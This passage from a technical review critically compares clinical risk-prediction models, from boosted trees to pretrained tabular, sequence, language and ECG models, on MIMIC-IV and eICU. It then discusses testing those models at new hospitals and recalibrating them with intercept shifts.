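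The statistical tests also overstate the evidence. For MIMIC-IV-ED, the paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁸ for differences between configurations, but this treats the 45 combinations as independent results. They come from three tasks, each repeated on 15 overlapping selections of the same patients. With only one independent result per task, the paper's test for comparing pairs of models could not give a p-value below 0.25 for MIMIC-IV-ED's three tasks or below 0.125 for eICU's four.

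Brima and Atemkeng use their rankings to recommend pretrained tabular models for data from one hospital and XGBoost for data from many. But their two databases also differ in department, tasks and inputs, and any of these differences could explain why the rankings changed. For instance, the eICU severity label combines signs such as ventilation, dialysis and a low coma score, and the prepared data included interventions and severity scores. If those stayed among the inputs, a model could do well by learning the rule that defines the label, and tree-based models such as XGBoost are particularly good at learning such rules. A better test would train the same models on one eICU task, first with data from a single large hospital and then with data from many.

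The researchers also describe their work as "cross-institutional", which could mislead readers, because they trained and tested separately on each database and never applied a model trained on one to the other. Their eICU split kept the outcome classes in proportion but did not hold out whole hospitals. The Boston patients are also a selected group, because the researchers identified them through a database of chest X-rays.

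Finally, the paper compares its macro F1 scores for mortality, 0.75 to 0.90, with published AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85 for APACHE II, an older version of the ICU score, but warns that these are not head-to-head comparisons. They are misleading even as a rough guide, because the two measures are on different scales. The ED model in the earlier worked example had an AUROC of 0.88 but a macro F1 of only 0.60. Also, none of the seven tasks predicts death separately, because death is one class among several possible destinations.

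TabPFN is changing quickly, and Intharah and colleagues have already tested version 3.5, so the order on either database may be different by now.

### Models pretrained on health records

TabPFN was trained on artificial tables, but a model can also be pretrained on real patients' histories. In *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model called ETHOS on MIMIC-IV and its ED records. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of coded events, sorting laboratory results into ten bands and adding markers for the time between events. ETHOS is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it was trained to predict the next event in the sequence.

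To estimate a risk, ETHOS generates at least 100 possible continuations of the patient's record. If an ICU admission occurs in 8 of 100, the estimate is 8%. One trained model can therefore estimate many outcomes, but the estimates contain random error. With 100 continuations, a patient whose risk is 5% according to the model will usually get an estimate somewhere between 1% and 9%. More continuations would narrow that range but require more computing.

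ETHOS had a higher AUROC than gradient boosting on all three tasks of the ED benchmark, but it used the patient's full recorded history, while the benchmark's models had triage data and a short summary of the past. In a more informative comparison, the researchers trained XGBoost on counts, sums, minimums and maximums of the same kinds of records over several time windows. ETHOS still did better on hospital death, ICU admission, long stays and a combination of the three. This is the best evidence so far that a model pretrained on health records can beat boosted trees on the Boston data.

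One of the paper's examples shows why such a model might predict less well at other hospitals. When a lactate test appeared in the record of a patient who later died, the patient's combined risk rose from 41% to 56% before the model had processed the result. The result was in the second-highest band, and it brought the estimate back down to its earlier level. The model had evidently learned that Boston doctors order this test when they are worried. The same dependence on testing habits can make simpler models less accurate elsewhere.

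The paper describes its Brier scores, between 0.01 and 0.14, as good to excellent, but readers can't judge them without the prevalence of each outcome.

### Language models

In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) replaced the codes in MIMIC-IV records with plain English descriptions and measured values. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model that anyone can download, first to predict the next piece of text in patients' histories and then to predict a particular outcome. They split the data by patient. These are the AUROCs for the main models.

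| Task | Prevalence | XGBoost, counts of codes | Transformer, codes | Mistral-7B, trained on the records | Mistral-7B, instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | 7.7% | 0.817 | 0.866 | 0.887 | 0.559 |
| Return to the ICU | 14.3% | 0.713 | 0.773 | 0.794 | 0.539 |
| Death in hospital | 2.8% | 0.868 | 0.911 | 0.932 | 0.627 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 21.2% | 0.742 | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.528 |

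The trained language model scores highest on every task, and its lead over XGBoost on ICU death is large. But XGBoost received only the number of times each code appeared, without measured values or the order of events. One lactate test therefore produced the same input whether the result was a normal 1.1 or a dangerous 8.0. When the researchers removed the measured values from their own model's input, its AUROC fell on all four tasks, so the lack of values almost certainly lowered XGBoost's performance. A fair comparison would give XGBoost the latest, lowest and highest value of each measurement.

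The transformer in the fourth column is a better comparison because it did receive values and timing. The language model's lead over it shrinks to between 0.010 and 0.021. The paper attributes the benefit to knowledge of medical language, noting that Mistral-7B fell to 0.772 on ICU death when given codes instead of descriptions. That drop probably overstates the effect. A much smaller transformer reached 0.866 with codes, so Mistral-7B seems to have had trouble learning thousands of unfamiliar symbols while most of its weights stayed fixed. The stronger evidence is that performance dropped substantially when the researchers shuffled the descriptions among a patient's events.

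Mistral-7B with instructions alone did little better than chance on three of the four tasks. This says more about a small model than about language models in general. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) is mainly about children with diabetes, but it also tests its system, Cedar, on MIMIC-IV. Cedar uses a language model and no training labels. It was compared with models trained on 2,239 patients:

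- For death within a year of discharge, Cedar had the highest AUROC of any model.
- For readmission within 30 days, it was 0.041 behind the best trained model.
- For death in hospital, predicted from the first 48 hours in the ICU, it lost by a wider margin than the AUROC alone suggests.

Death within a year depends heavily on a person's illnesses, which a language model can interpret from general medical knowledge. Short-term survival in the ICU may depend more on exact measurements and how they interact, so training on similar patients helps. The evidence is weak because each test used only 250 patients. With 62 readmissions among them, the margin of error for a single AUROC is about ±0.08, twice the gap the paper reports.

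Fine-tuning also helped small models in the ED. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) fine-tuned eight of them on 2,083 MIMIC-IV-ED cases. They wanted models that a hospital could run on its own computers without sending records to an outside company. Fine-tuning raised one model's exact agreement with the nurse's triage level from 48% to 66%. The best fine-tuned models beat Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not fine-tuned, at predicting triage levels and specialist referrals, but not at predicting diagnoses. Newer Claude models have since replaced both.

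The data limit what these results can show about triage. Always answering "level 2" would be right 46% of the time, so 48% before training is close to no skill. The patient's story came from the discharge note, which a doctor writes long after triage. Only patients with such a note were included, which left 12 at level 4 and none at level 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced the reference answers for referrals. The target is the nurse's own decision, so a model with a perfect score would repeat the nurses' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not test boosted trees, which could have used the age and vital signs in the same records.

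### Adding the electrocardiogram

A language model mostly uses, in a different way, information that a tree model could also have. An electrocardiogram (ECG) waveform adds new information, since the usual tables contain at most a few measurements from it, such as the interval between heartbeats. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues built a neural network that combines a ten-second waveform with 470 clinical variables from the first 90 minutes of an ED visit, and compared it with XGBoost on 15 outcomes, four of which appear below.

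| Outcome | XGBoost, clinical data | XGBoost, clinical data and ECG measurements | Neural network, clinical data and ECG waveform |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU admission within 24 hours | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.915 |
| Death within 24 hours | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.960 |
| Drugs to strengthen the heartbeat | 0.655 | 0.806 | 0.940 |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 0.483 | 0.506 | 0.698 |
| Average of all 15 outcomes | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.912 |

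The average gives every outcome equal weight, so much of the gap comes from rare outcomes on which XGBoost did badly. XGBoost ranked patients slightly worse than chance on severe lack of oxygen, which occurred in only 555 samples, about 28 of them in the test set. Another rare outcome, the use of drugs to strengthen the heartbeat, would have occurred in only about 19 test samples. For ICU admission, which was much more common, the neural network's advantage over XGBoost with clinical data was 0.034.

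Even that advantage could come from the waveform, the change of model, or both. XGBoost ran on standard settings, and the researchers did not train a neural network on the clinical data alone, which would have separated the two effects. The waveform is clearly informative, since a network using only the waveform reached an average AUROC of 0.857. But part of the improvement could come from how the network handles the clinical variables. For example, removing the columns that mark missing values lowered its average AUROC from 0.912 to 0.899.

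*Serial 12-Lead Electrocardiogram–Based Deep-Learning Model for Hospital Admission Prediction* (Altintepe and Ozyoruk, 2025) used every ECG from a visit, along with repeated vital signs, to predict hospital admission. The study included 30,421 patients in Boston with chest pain, breathlessness or fainting. Its comparison model, a random forest, used the laboratory results, medicines and history but not the vital signs over time.

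| Patients | Random forest | ECG only | Everything combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with a median of 0.3 hours from triage to prediction | 0.886 | 0.852 | 0.911 |
| Those with two or more ECGs, median 6.5 hours | 0.911 | 0.859 | 0.924 |

The combined model's lead halves in the second row, where most blood results are available. In the full group, 60% of patients had no creatinine result yet, compared with 10% of those with two or more ECGs. This suggests that waveforms are most useful early in a visit, before laboratory results arrive, although the two rows also contain different kinds of patient.

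At the thresholds the researchers chose, the difference for all patients is roughly 23 fewer false alarms per 1,000 visits (100 compared with 123) and about four more correctly predicted admissions. Some of this gain may come from the vital signs rather than the ECGs.

Both models predict at the time of the patient's last ECG, but nobody in the ED knows then that it will be the last. The inputs include the number of ECGs in the visit and the time before the final one, and the random forest relied on that time more than on almost any other input. A hospital would have to make a prediction after every ECG, and the models might then score lower.

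### Picking a model in practice

Published scores from separate papers can't show which model is best, even when the task has the same name. *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (2024), which introduced ETHOS, reports an AUROC of 0.927 for death in the ICU, predicted at ICU admission. Gupta and colleagues report 0.887 for their best model on a task with the same description. They used a later version of MIMIC-IV and prepared it differently, so the gap may have nothing to do with the models. The ETHOS paper likewise compared its results with other groups' published scores without retraining their models on its own patient data.

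A fair comparison uses the same patients, moment of prediction and information for every model, with similar effort spent on tuning each. By that standard, pretrained tabular models match or slightly beat boosted trees on MIMIC-IV-ED but do worse on eICU. ETHOS probably beats boosted trees on Boston hospital data. Fine-tuned language models and ECG models might too, but nobody has yet tested them against a well-tuned tree model given the same measurements. For ECGs, researchers could run this test by using a neural network to condense the waveform into a few dozen numbers, then giving those to XGBoost as extra columns.

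Computing time also matters, mostly for training. Gupta and colleagues needed about 85 hours on a high-end graphics processor to adapt Mistral-7B to the records and another 26 for the ICU mortality task. The finished model took 0.3 seconds per patient, compared with 0.0002 seconds for XGBoost, and either is fast enough for an ED. Training is the harder part for a hospital, which may have to repeat it whenever its patients or record system change.

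A new project can sensibly start with logistic regression and a tuned XGBoost model, using the measured values and a few columns for recent changes. TabPFN or TabICL takes little extra effort to try on the same table, although the training table may have to be cut down to fit in memory. A sequence, text or waveform model is worth using if it reduces false alarms or finds more patients at the threshold the hospital will use, and if its risk estimates are at least as well calibrated. Gupta and colleagues' language model had the lowest Brier score on all four tasks and nearly perfect calibration slopes for readmission, but on the two mortality tasks some models with higher Brier scores were better calibrated by certain measures.

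## Testing a model at hospitals it was not trained on

A model that ranks one hospital's patients well may do worse at another, and most studies don't check. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in ICU patients. Only 84 of them (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had supplied no training data. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at the new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 for about half of the models, and by 0.391 for one, but rose by more than 0.05 for 5.5%. Moving a model to another hospital can't improve the model itself, so these gains also need an explanation.

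### Why performance changes between hospitals

Case mix can change the AUROC even when every risk estimate is correct. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, and 100 die at each. At the first, half of the patients have a true risk of 1% and half have 19%. At the second, half have a risk of 8% and half have 12%. A model that knew these risks exactly would have an AUROC of 0.75 at the first hospital and 0.56 at the second, because the second hospital's patients' risks are more alike. Case mix differs widely in real data too, and in the data that Rockenschaub and colleagues prepared for their study of four ICU databases, 72% of admissions in Amsterdam were surgical, compared with 19% in eICU.

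Prevalence affects the size of the risk estimates. In the same data, 5.5% of eligible eICU patients died in the ICU, compared with 15.8% in Amsterdam. If nothing else differed, a model trained on eICU would have the same AUROC in Amsterdam but would underestimate the odds of death there by a factor of 3.2. A patient with an estimated risk of 10% would have a true risk of 26%.

Treatment policy can change the outcome that a model predicts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score*, note that Korean EDs have treated some patients with septic shock without sending them to an ICU. A model trained there to predict ICU admission would learn that such patients are sometimes not admitted, which may not be true elsewhere.

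Models that rely on which tests staff order have a similar problem, as the lactate example showed. Differences in equipment and record-keeping can also change the inputs, even if the patients are the same.

If hospitals differ only in case mix, a model's risk estimates can still be correct for each patient. If they differ in treatment, testing or recording, the same measurements can correspond to a different risk, which makes the model's estimates wrong.

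Comparing two hospitals' data in advance doesn't reliably predict how much performance a model trained at one will lose at the other. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) found statistically significant differences between every pair of the ten largest hospitals in its eICU data, but the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss in performance. Region, number of beds and teaching status explained only some of the differences between hospitals.

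### Designs for an external test

| Design | Training data | Test data | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital to another | One hospital | One other hospital | Performance at that particular hospital |
| Leave one hospital out | All hospitals except one, repeated for each | The hospital left out | Performance at a new hospital of a similar kind, and how much it varies |
| Hold out a group of hospitals | Some of the hospitals | Each remaining hospital separately | The same, but for a single trained model |
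| Leave one database out | All databases except one, repeated for each | The database left out | Performance where the country, record system or data preparation may also differ |

In all four designs, the number of test hospitals matters as well as the number of patients. A test on 50,000 patients at one hospital measures the model's performance there precisely but gives little evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. Testing on many hospitals helps only if researchers report the results for each. An AUROC calculated on all the patients together includes pairs from different hospitals, whom no nurse or doctor has to rank against each other, and it can be higher than the AUROC at any individual hospital.

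Leaving a whole database out of training is usually a harder test than leaving out one hospital from a database used for training. But so much differs between databases that researchers can't easily tell what caused a drop in performance.

None of these designs shows how well a model could have done at the new hospital. To find out, researchers need to train a second model on that hospital's own records and compare the two models on the same test patients.

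### Training at many hospitals

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 stays at the 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 eligible stays each. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals and held out the rest. The model predicted death in hospital from 82 inputs, mostly vital signs and laboratory results from the first day in the ICU. The inputs did not include treatments.

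| | Tested within the training hospitals | Range across the held-out hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.854 | 0.688 to 0.933 |
| Observed deaths / expected deaths | 0.998 | 0.56 to 1.43 |

On average, the AUROC was only slightly lower at the new hospitals than at the training hospitals. Some of the variation between hospitals is due to chance. A hospital with 500 stays would have about 45 deaths at eICU's overall rate, so an AUROC between about 0.78 and 0.93 would be unsurprising. The lowest result, 0.688, is probably too low for chance to explain.

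The ratios of observed to expected deaths are more worrying. At one hospital, 56 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, and at another 143 died. APACHE IV uses the same ratio to compare the quality of hospitals, so a low ratio alone can't show whether the model overestimates risk at a hospital or the hospital saves more patients.

Johnson and colleagues then compared this model with one trained locally at hospital 73, the largest in their test set. They set aside 500 of its patients for testing and trained the local model on the rest, adding 200 at a time. They repeated this 50 times, reshuffling the patients each time. The local model's average AUROC was 0.614 with the first 200 patients and 0.796 with 2,400. The model trained at the other hospitals reached 0.849 without training on any patients from hospital 73. The pattern was similar at two more hospitals.

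Fitting 82 inputs to 200 patients puts a local model at a severe disadvantage, and a model with fewer inputs would probably have done better with so few patients. The gap at 2,400 patients is stronger evidence that a model trained elsewhere ranks patients better than a local one, and many hospitals would need years to collect that many ICU records.

### Training at one hospital

Singh and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict the same outcome from the same database, but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained a separate model at each of the ten largest hospitals and tested it at the other nine. They used 1,631 stays from each hospital so that differences in size would not affect the comparison. The models had 14 inputs, taken from an older severity score called SAPS II. They then repeated this with four US regions, using 5,000 stays from each.

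| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC at the new site | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Middle half of the AUROCs | 0.778 to 0.832 | 0.795 to 0.813 |
| Median change in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Median calibration slope (ideal 1) | 0.853 | 0.968 |

Performance fell by more than 0.065 in a quarter of the transfers between hospitals and rose by more than 0.032 in another quarter. Much of this spread may be noise, because the researchers measured each model's performance at its own hospital on only about 163 stays, which would include 6 to 15 deaths at typical death rates. The low calibration slope is harder to explain as noise, and suggests that the models had overfitted their small training sets.

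Hospital 73 appears in both studies and helps to reconcile them. Models that Singh and colleagues trained there lost a median of 0.087 when tested at other hospitals, partly because hospital 73 had an unusually low death rate. Johnson and colleagues found that a model trained at many other hospitals could still rank hospital 73's patients well.

Both findings can be right, because a pattern that exists at only one hospital can dominate a model trained there but has much less influence on a model trained at 23. Johnson and colleagues also trained on roughly 25,000 stays, while each of Singh and colleagues' hospital models had fewer than 1,500. The regional results can't separate the effect of hospital variety from that of the amount of data, because each region provided both a greater variety of hospitals and three times as many stays. Pike's comparison of equally large training sets, described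 earlier, suggests that variety helps even when the amount of data is the same.

Even in the more optimistic study, the model's performance differed greatly between hospitals. A hospital that chose the model for its average performance could have been the one where the AUROC was 0.688.

### Missed deaths by race

Singh and colleagues also compared how often their models missed deaths in different racial groups. They combined African American, Hispanic and Asian patients into one group and everyone else into another. They flagged patients whose estimated risk was above the test hospital's death rate, then calculated what share of the patients who died in each group had not been flagged.

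When models were transferred between hospitals, the typical difference between the groups was about 9 percentage points, sometimes to the disadvantage of the minority group and sometimes of the majority. When models were transferred between regions, the difference was 4 points. The researchers conclude that pooling hospitals by region almost closed the gap in AUROC but did not remove the differences by race.

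The size of these differences is uncertain. Hospital 338 had only 74 patients in the minority group, of whom three to seven would have died at typical death rates. One more missed death would change the result by 14 to 33 percentage points. Singh and colleagues also ignored the direction of each difference when calculating the typical size, so chance alone would produce a figure above zero. Tripling the sample would reduce a purely random difference of 9 points to about 5, close to the 4 points they found between regions.

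For models trained in the Midwest and tested in the West, the share of missed deaths was 6.4 percentage points higher in the minority group, but the 95% interval ran from 7.7 points lower to 17.4 points higher. A separate test gave a very small p-value for this difference. It treated 100 overlapping samples of the same patients as independent, which makes the result look much more certain than it is.

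The study gives good reason to check racial groups separately, since an AUROC for all patients can't show whether a model misses more deaths in one group. It doesn't establish how large the differences between groups are, or that transferring the model to other hospitals caused them.

### Four databases and three outcomes

The hospitals in eICU all used the same telehealth service, which may make it easier for a model trained at some of them to work at the others. Rockenschaub and colleagues ran a broader test with AmsterdamUMCdb, HiRID from Switzerland, MIMIC-IV and eICU. These databases contained 334,812 ICU stays between 2003 and 2019, of which 311,400 remained after the researchers removed children and stays with too little data. They predicted death in the ICU once, after 24 hours, and acute kidney injury and sepsis every hour, with a 6-hour horizon.

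The neural networks received the same 52 inputs in every database, mainly vital signs and laboratory results. They also received indicators for missing values, but not medicines, procedures or existing illnesses. Three types of network gave similar results.

Models trained on one database usually did worse on the others. The largest loss in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney injury model trained on the Amsterdam data and tested on eICU. Models trained on MIMIC-IV or eICU transferred better, particularly to each other. Many papers use only these two databases, so their results come from one of the easier transfers.

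The researchers then trained models on three databases together and tested them on the fourth. For each outcome, the table compares these pooled models with local models, which were trained on the test database itself. It includes only the two databases where the local models had the lowest and highest results.

| Outcome | Test database | Trained on the same database | Trained on the other three | Difference |
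|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 | −0.051 |
| Death in the ICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 | −0.028 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 | −0.143 |
| Kidney injury | AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 | −0.029 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 | −0.030 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 | −0.029 |

In most cases, the pooled model did about as well as the best model trained on any one of the other databases. Pooling is useful because nobody knows in advance which single database will suit a new hospital best. It did not solve every problem, though, as the kidney injury result for HiRID shows.

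Pooled models also often overestimated risk, even after researchers recalibrated them on held-out patients from the training databases. Differences in prevalence probably explain part of this. In the three databases used to train the kidney injury model tested in Amsterdam, 37% of eligible stays included kidney injury, compared with 19% in Amsterdam. *External Validation of Mortality Prediction Models for Critical Illness* (Cox, Wiersema and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that discrimination held up at new sites but calibration was poor.

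### How a stable AUROC can hide a loss

Rockenschaub and colleagues report that a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV. Someone with only those two figures would conclude that the model performed as well on MIMIC-IV as on eICU, and perhaps better.

A model trained on MIMIC-IV predicted sepsis in the Boston patients with an AUROC of 0.824 (the paper's results section gives 0.816). These patients were easier to rank than those in eICU, but the model trained on eICU gained less from this than it could have. Given one patient about to develop sepsis and one who was not, the eICU model would rank them incorrectly in about 23 of 100 pairs, compared with about 18 for the MIMIC-IV model.

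Part of the shortfall may come from the sepsis labels, which required a culture in MIMIC-IV but not in eICU. A hospital using the model would get the weaker performance whatever the cause.

In their later review, Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting a locally trained model when researchers can't make the two groups of patients comparable. The local result is only a rough upper limit, since the model may overfit to the hospital's practices. At a small hospital it may not be an upper limit at all, as at hospital 73. Even so, a transferred model that scores well below a local one has clearly lost performance in the transfer.

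### Algorithms designed to generalise

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training patients, so a pattern that works at only one large site can still reduce it. Several algorithms are designed to favour patterns that hold at every site, and Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five of them. The last two columns give the AUROC for predicting kidney injury in a database not used for training.

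| Training method | What it adds | HiRID | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | Nothing | 0.683 | 0.804 |
| CORAL | Makes the network's internal representations of patients similar across sites | 0.713 | 0.723 |
| VREx | Penalises differences in error between sites | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| Fishr | Makes the adjustments to the weights similar across sites | 0.730 | 0.636 |
| MLDG | Treats some training sites as test sites during training | 0.682 | 0.743 |
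| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the site with the highest error | 0.686 | 0.815 |

VREx gave the biggest improvement in the study, 0.071 on HiRID, but lowered performance by 0.148 on eICU. A researcher with no data from the new hospital couldn't have known which result to expect. GroupDRO was the safest choice because it was never significantly worse than ordinary training across the 12 combinations of outcome and database, and was significantly better in two.

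Even those two improvements are weak evidence. The researchers counted a difference as significant at p < 0.1, which required the same method to do better in all five repetitions. Across 60 comparisons, about two such improvements would appear by chance even if the repetitions were independent.

These algorithms had only three training databases to compare, and eICU counted as one despite its 208 hospitals. With so few databases, a pattern can easily appear in all of them by coincidence and not hold elsewhere. Treating each eICU hospital as a separate site would provide more comparisons but might leave less room to improve on ordinary models. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite earlier work that divided eICU by region and found that ordinary models already transferred well, which agrees with the regional AUROCs of Singh and colleagues. For now, the evidence better supports adding hospitals to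 the training data than changing the algorithm.

### A Korean emergency department model in Boston

ED models are harder to test at other hospitals, because MIMIC-IV-ED covers only one hospital and eICU doesn't include patients who were sent home from the ED. Chang and colleagues trained a model on 414,748 adults who came to the ED of a large hospital in Seoul, then tested it on 410,880 patients in MIMIC-IV-ED. The model predicts several events within 24 hours and updates its estimates as new measurements arrive. The full version uses six vital signs and seven laboratory results, and a simpler version uses only the vital signs. The researchers compared both with the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older points-based score similar to NEWS.

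| Outcome | Full model, Seoul | Full model, Boston | Vital signs only, Boston | MEWS, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.934 | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.828 |
| Respiratory support | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.837 | 0.706 |
| ICU admission | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.815 | 0.688 |
| Septic shock | 0.936 | 0.872 | 0.905 | 0.874 |

Laboratory results had raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.014 in Seoul, but in Boston the full model did worse than the simpler one on every outcome, by 0.033 to 0.078. For septic shock, the full model was no better than MEWS, a score that staff can add up by hand.

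How the researchers handled missing tests may explain much of this. They scaled every measurement from 0 to 1 and then replaced missing values with 0, the same value as the lowest result. A missing lactate therefore looks like a reassuringly low one, and a missing arterial pH looks like extremely acidic blood, a sign of severe illness. The network could learn what these zeros usually indicated about patients in Seoul, but if Boston doctors order the tests for different patients, the zeros indicate something else there. Vital signs are less affected because staff measure them in almost everyone.

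Respiratory support had the largest loss, 0.150. Some of it could come from the label, since staff at the Boston ED did not clearly document many interventions. A version that Chang and colleagues retrained on a small part of the Boston data reached 0.897, close to the result in Seoul, so the Boston patients were not harder to rank.

The Boston comparison uses only the AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the alarm thresholds would also transfer. That check is especially important for this model because the researchers weighted patients with an event about 11 times as heavily as the others in training. In Seoul, only 25% of the cases that scored at least 0.975 for respiratory support went on to need it. Staff at another hospital could not treat the score as a probability or assume that the same threshold would raise the same number of false alarms.

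### Pairing MIMIC-IV with eICU

Most external tests of ICU models use MIMIC, eICU or both. Of the 84 studies with an external test in the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues, 70 used a version of at least one of these databases, and 36 used no others. Researchers choose them because they are large, documented and available. However, two recent papers show that such a test can be less demanding than it looks.

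In *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) trained a boosted tree model on heart attack patients in eICU. With all its inputs, the model had an AUROC of 0.920 for death within 6 hours. For the external test, they trained a version that used only the eight most important inputs. Its AUROC was 0.862 on eICU and 0.800 on MIMIC-IV.

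They describe this as a successful validation, although the transfer lowered the score by 0.062, in addition to the 0.058 lost by removing inputs. Testing an eight-input model is reasonable because other hospitals can use it more easily, but the test provides no external evidence for the version that scored 0.920.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio*, had a more serious problem with inputs. They trained models on 3,637 sepsis patients in eICU and tested them on 3,300 in MIMIC-IV, which doesn't contain the models' most important input, the APACHE IV score. The software replaced each missing score with the average score of the five most similar eICU patients, which gave almost all the MIMIC-IV patients similar values.

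The logistic regression's AUROC for death in hospital nevertheless rose from 0.699 to 0.723. Losing its best input can't have made the model better, so the Boston patients were probably easier to rank. Comparing it with a model trained on the Boston patients would have shown how much the transfer lowered the AUROC, as in the sepsis example. Wang and colleagues say the result confirms "robust generalizability across independent multicenter datasets", although MIMIC-IV comes from a single hospital.

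Hospital mortality was 29.5% in the Boston group and 18.3% in eICU. The researchers report reasonable calibration in their results, but in their limitations they say the models tend to underestimate risk in Boston. Hospitals should follow the researchers' recommendation to recalibrate the models before use.

Both databases are American, and the eICU records are more than a decade old, so a good result on them doesn't show that a model works in another country or with current treatments. Training on eICU and testing on MIMIC-IV adds evidence from only one new hospital, however many patients it treated. Testing in the other direction covers up to 208 new hospitals, but a single AUROC for all of them can hide failures like the one Johnson and colleagues found.

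Reusing the same databases also weakens the evidence. If researchers keep only the methods that work on both, the test hospitals gradually influence the design of new models, even when none of their patients appear in the training data.

The AUROC can also change little when a model becomes much less useful. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 sepsis prediction competition in which the AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital. When the organisers scored the models on whether their warnings came at a useful time, the models scored worse at that hospital than if they had made no predictions.

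The Global Open Source Severity of Illness Score (GOSSIS-1), which predicts death in hospital, was developed with data from 131,051 eICU patients and 249,229 patients in Australia and New Zealand. Its lead developer, Jesse Raffa, told MIT News that it would be hard to say whether a model built on American patients was relevant to an Australian one. The developers tested GOSSIS-1 on 30% of the combined data and found good discrimination and calibration in each country, but the test patients came from the same collections as the training patients. *Mortality Prediction Performance Under Geographical, Temporal, and COVID-19 Pandemic Dataset Shift* (Tohyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) has since examined how the model performs in different places and periods.

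*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, which updates the SOFA organ failure score, draws on 1,319 ICUs in nine countries, including Brazil and Nepal. It uses records from 2.1 million patients for development and internal validation alone. Few research groups could work on that scale, but others can still choose test hospitals that resemble the ones where they expect staff to use the model. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest, for example, testing a model meant for Germany at a range of German hospitals. For a single hospital, a test on its own recent records would be more informative than another test of transfer between the Boston and eICU data, provided enough of its patients had the outcome.

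## Adapting a model to a new hospital

A hospital can use its own records to adjust a model built elsewhere. The more records it has, the more of the model it can reliably change.

| Option | What changes | What the hospital needs | Can the AUROC change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model as it is | Nothing | Enough outcomes to check the estimates | No |
| Shift the intercept | One number, added to every patient's log-odds | Some outcomes, or only the overall death rate | No |
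| Refit the intercept and slope | Two numbers | More outcomes | No |
| Refit the model | The weights, or the values the trees add | More patients still | Yes |
| Train a new model | Everything | Usually thousands of patients | Yes |

The second and third options are forms of recalibration, which keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk. When Johnson and colleagues refitted the intercept and slope of their eICU model at hospital 73, its AUROC stayed at 0.849 however many local patients they used.

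Rescaling each measurement using the new hospital's own mean and standard deviation, which requires no outcome data, made no noticeable difference. It can also remove useful information, such as a faster average pulse among patients who are more ill than those at other hospitals.

### Working out an intercept shift

If two hospitals differ only in prevalence, the correction is the difference between their log-odds:

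shift = log(new rate / (1 − new rate)) − log(old rate / (1 − old rate))

The ICU death rates mentioned earlier, 15.8% in Amsterdam and 5.5% in eICU, have log-odds of −1.67 and −2.84, so moving a model from Amsterdam to the American hospitals requires shifting its log-odds by −1.17. A patient with an estimated risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. The shift lowers this to −2.02, or a risk of 12%.

| Original estimate | After the shift |
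|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 55% |

Without the shift, a hospital with a 10% threshold would flag every patient whose true risk was above 3.3%.

This is the same correction used after random resampling. It works only if the patients who die have the same mix of measurements at both hospitals, and so do the patients who survive. Moving a model to another hospital doesn't guarantee either condition.

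### When more than prevalence differs

Suppose the new hospital has a lower death rate because its patients are less ill, and the model already gives them lower estimates. The model's average estimate there might be 5.5% without adjustment. Applying the shift of −1.17 would then lower a correct estimate of 30% to 12%, and staff would miss patients whom the original model would have flagged.

The safer method is to run the model on local patients with known outcomes and find the shift that makes the expected number of deaths equal the observed number. If the model predicts an average risk of 8% and 5.5% of patients die, the shift is only about −0.5. Hospitals that can't link outcomes to individual estimates can fall back on the formula based on two death rates.

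Shifting a model's predictions to fit a new hospital can still fail if that hospital orders tests differently. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts lower risk when a lactate result is missing, but the new hospital tests fewer patients, so a missing result there may not indicate low risk.

| Patients | Average estimate | Expected deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 without a lactate result | 2.5% | 20 | 36 |
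| 200 with a lactate result | 18% | 36 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 5.6% | 56 | 56 |

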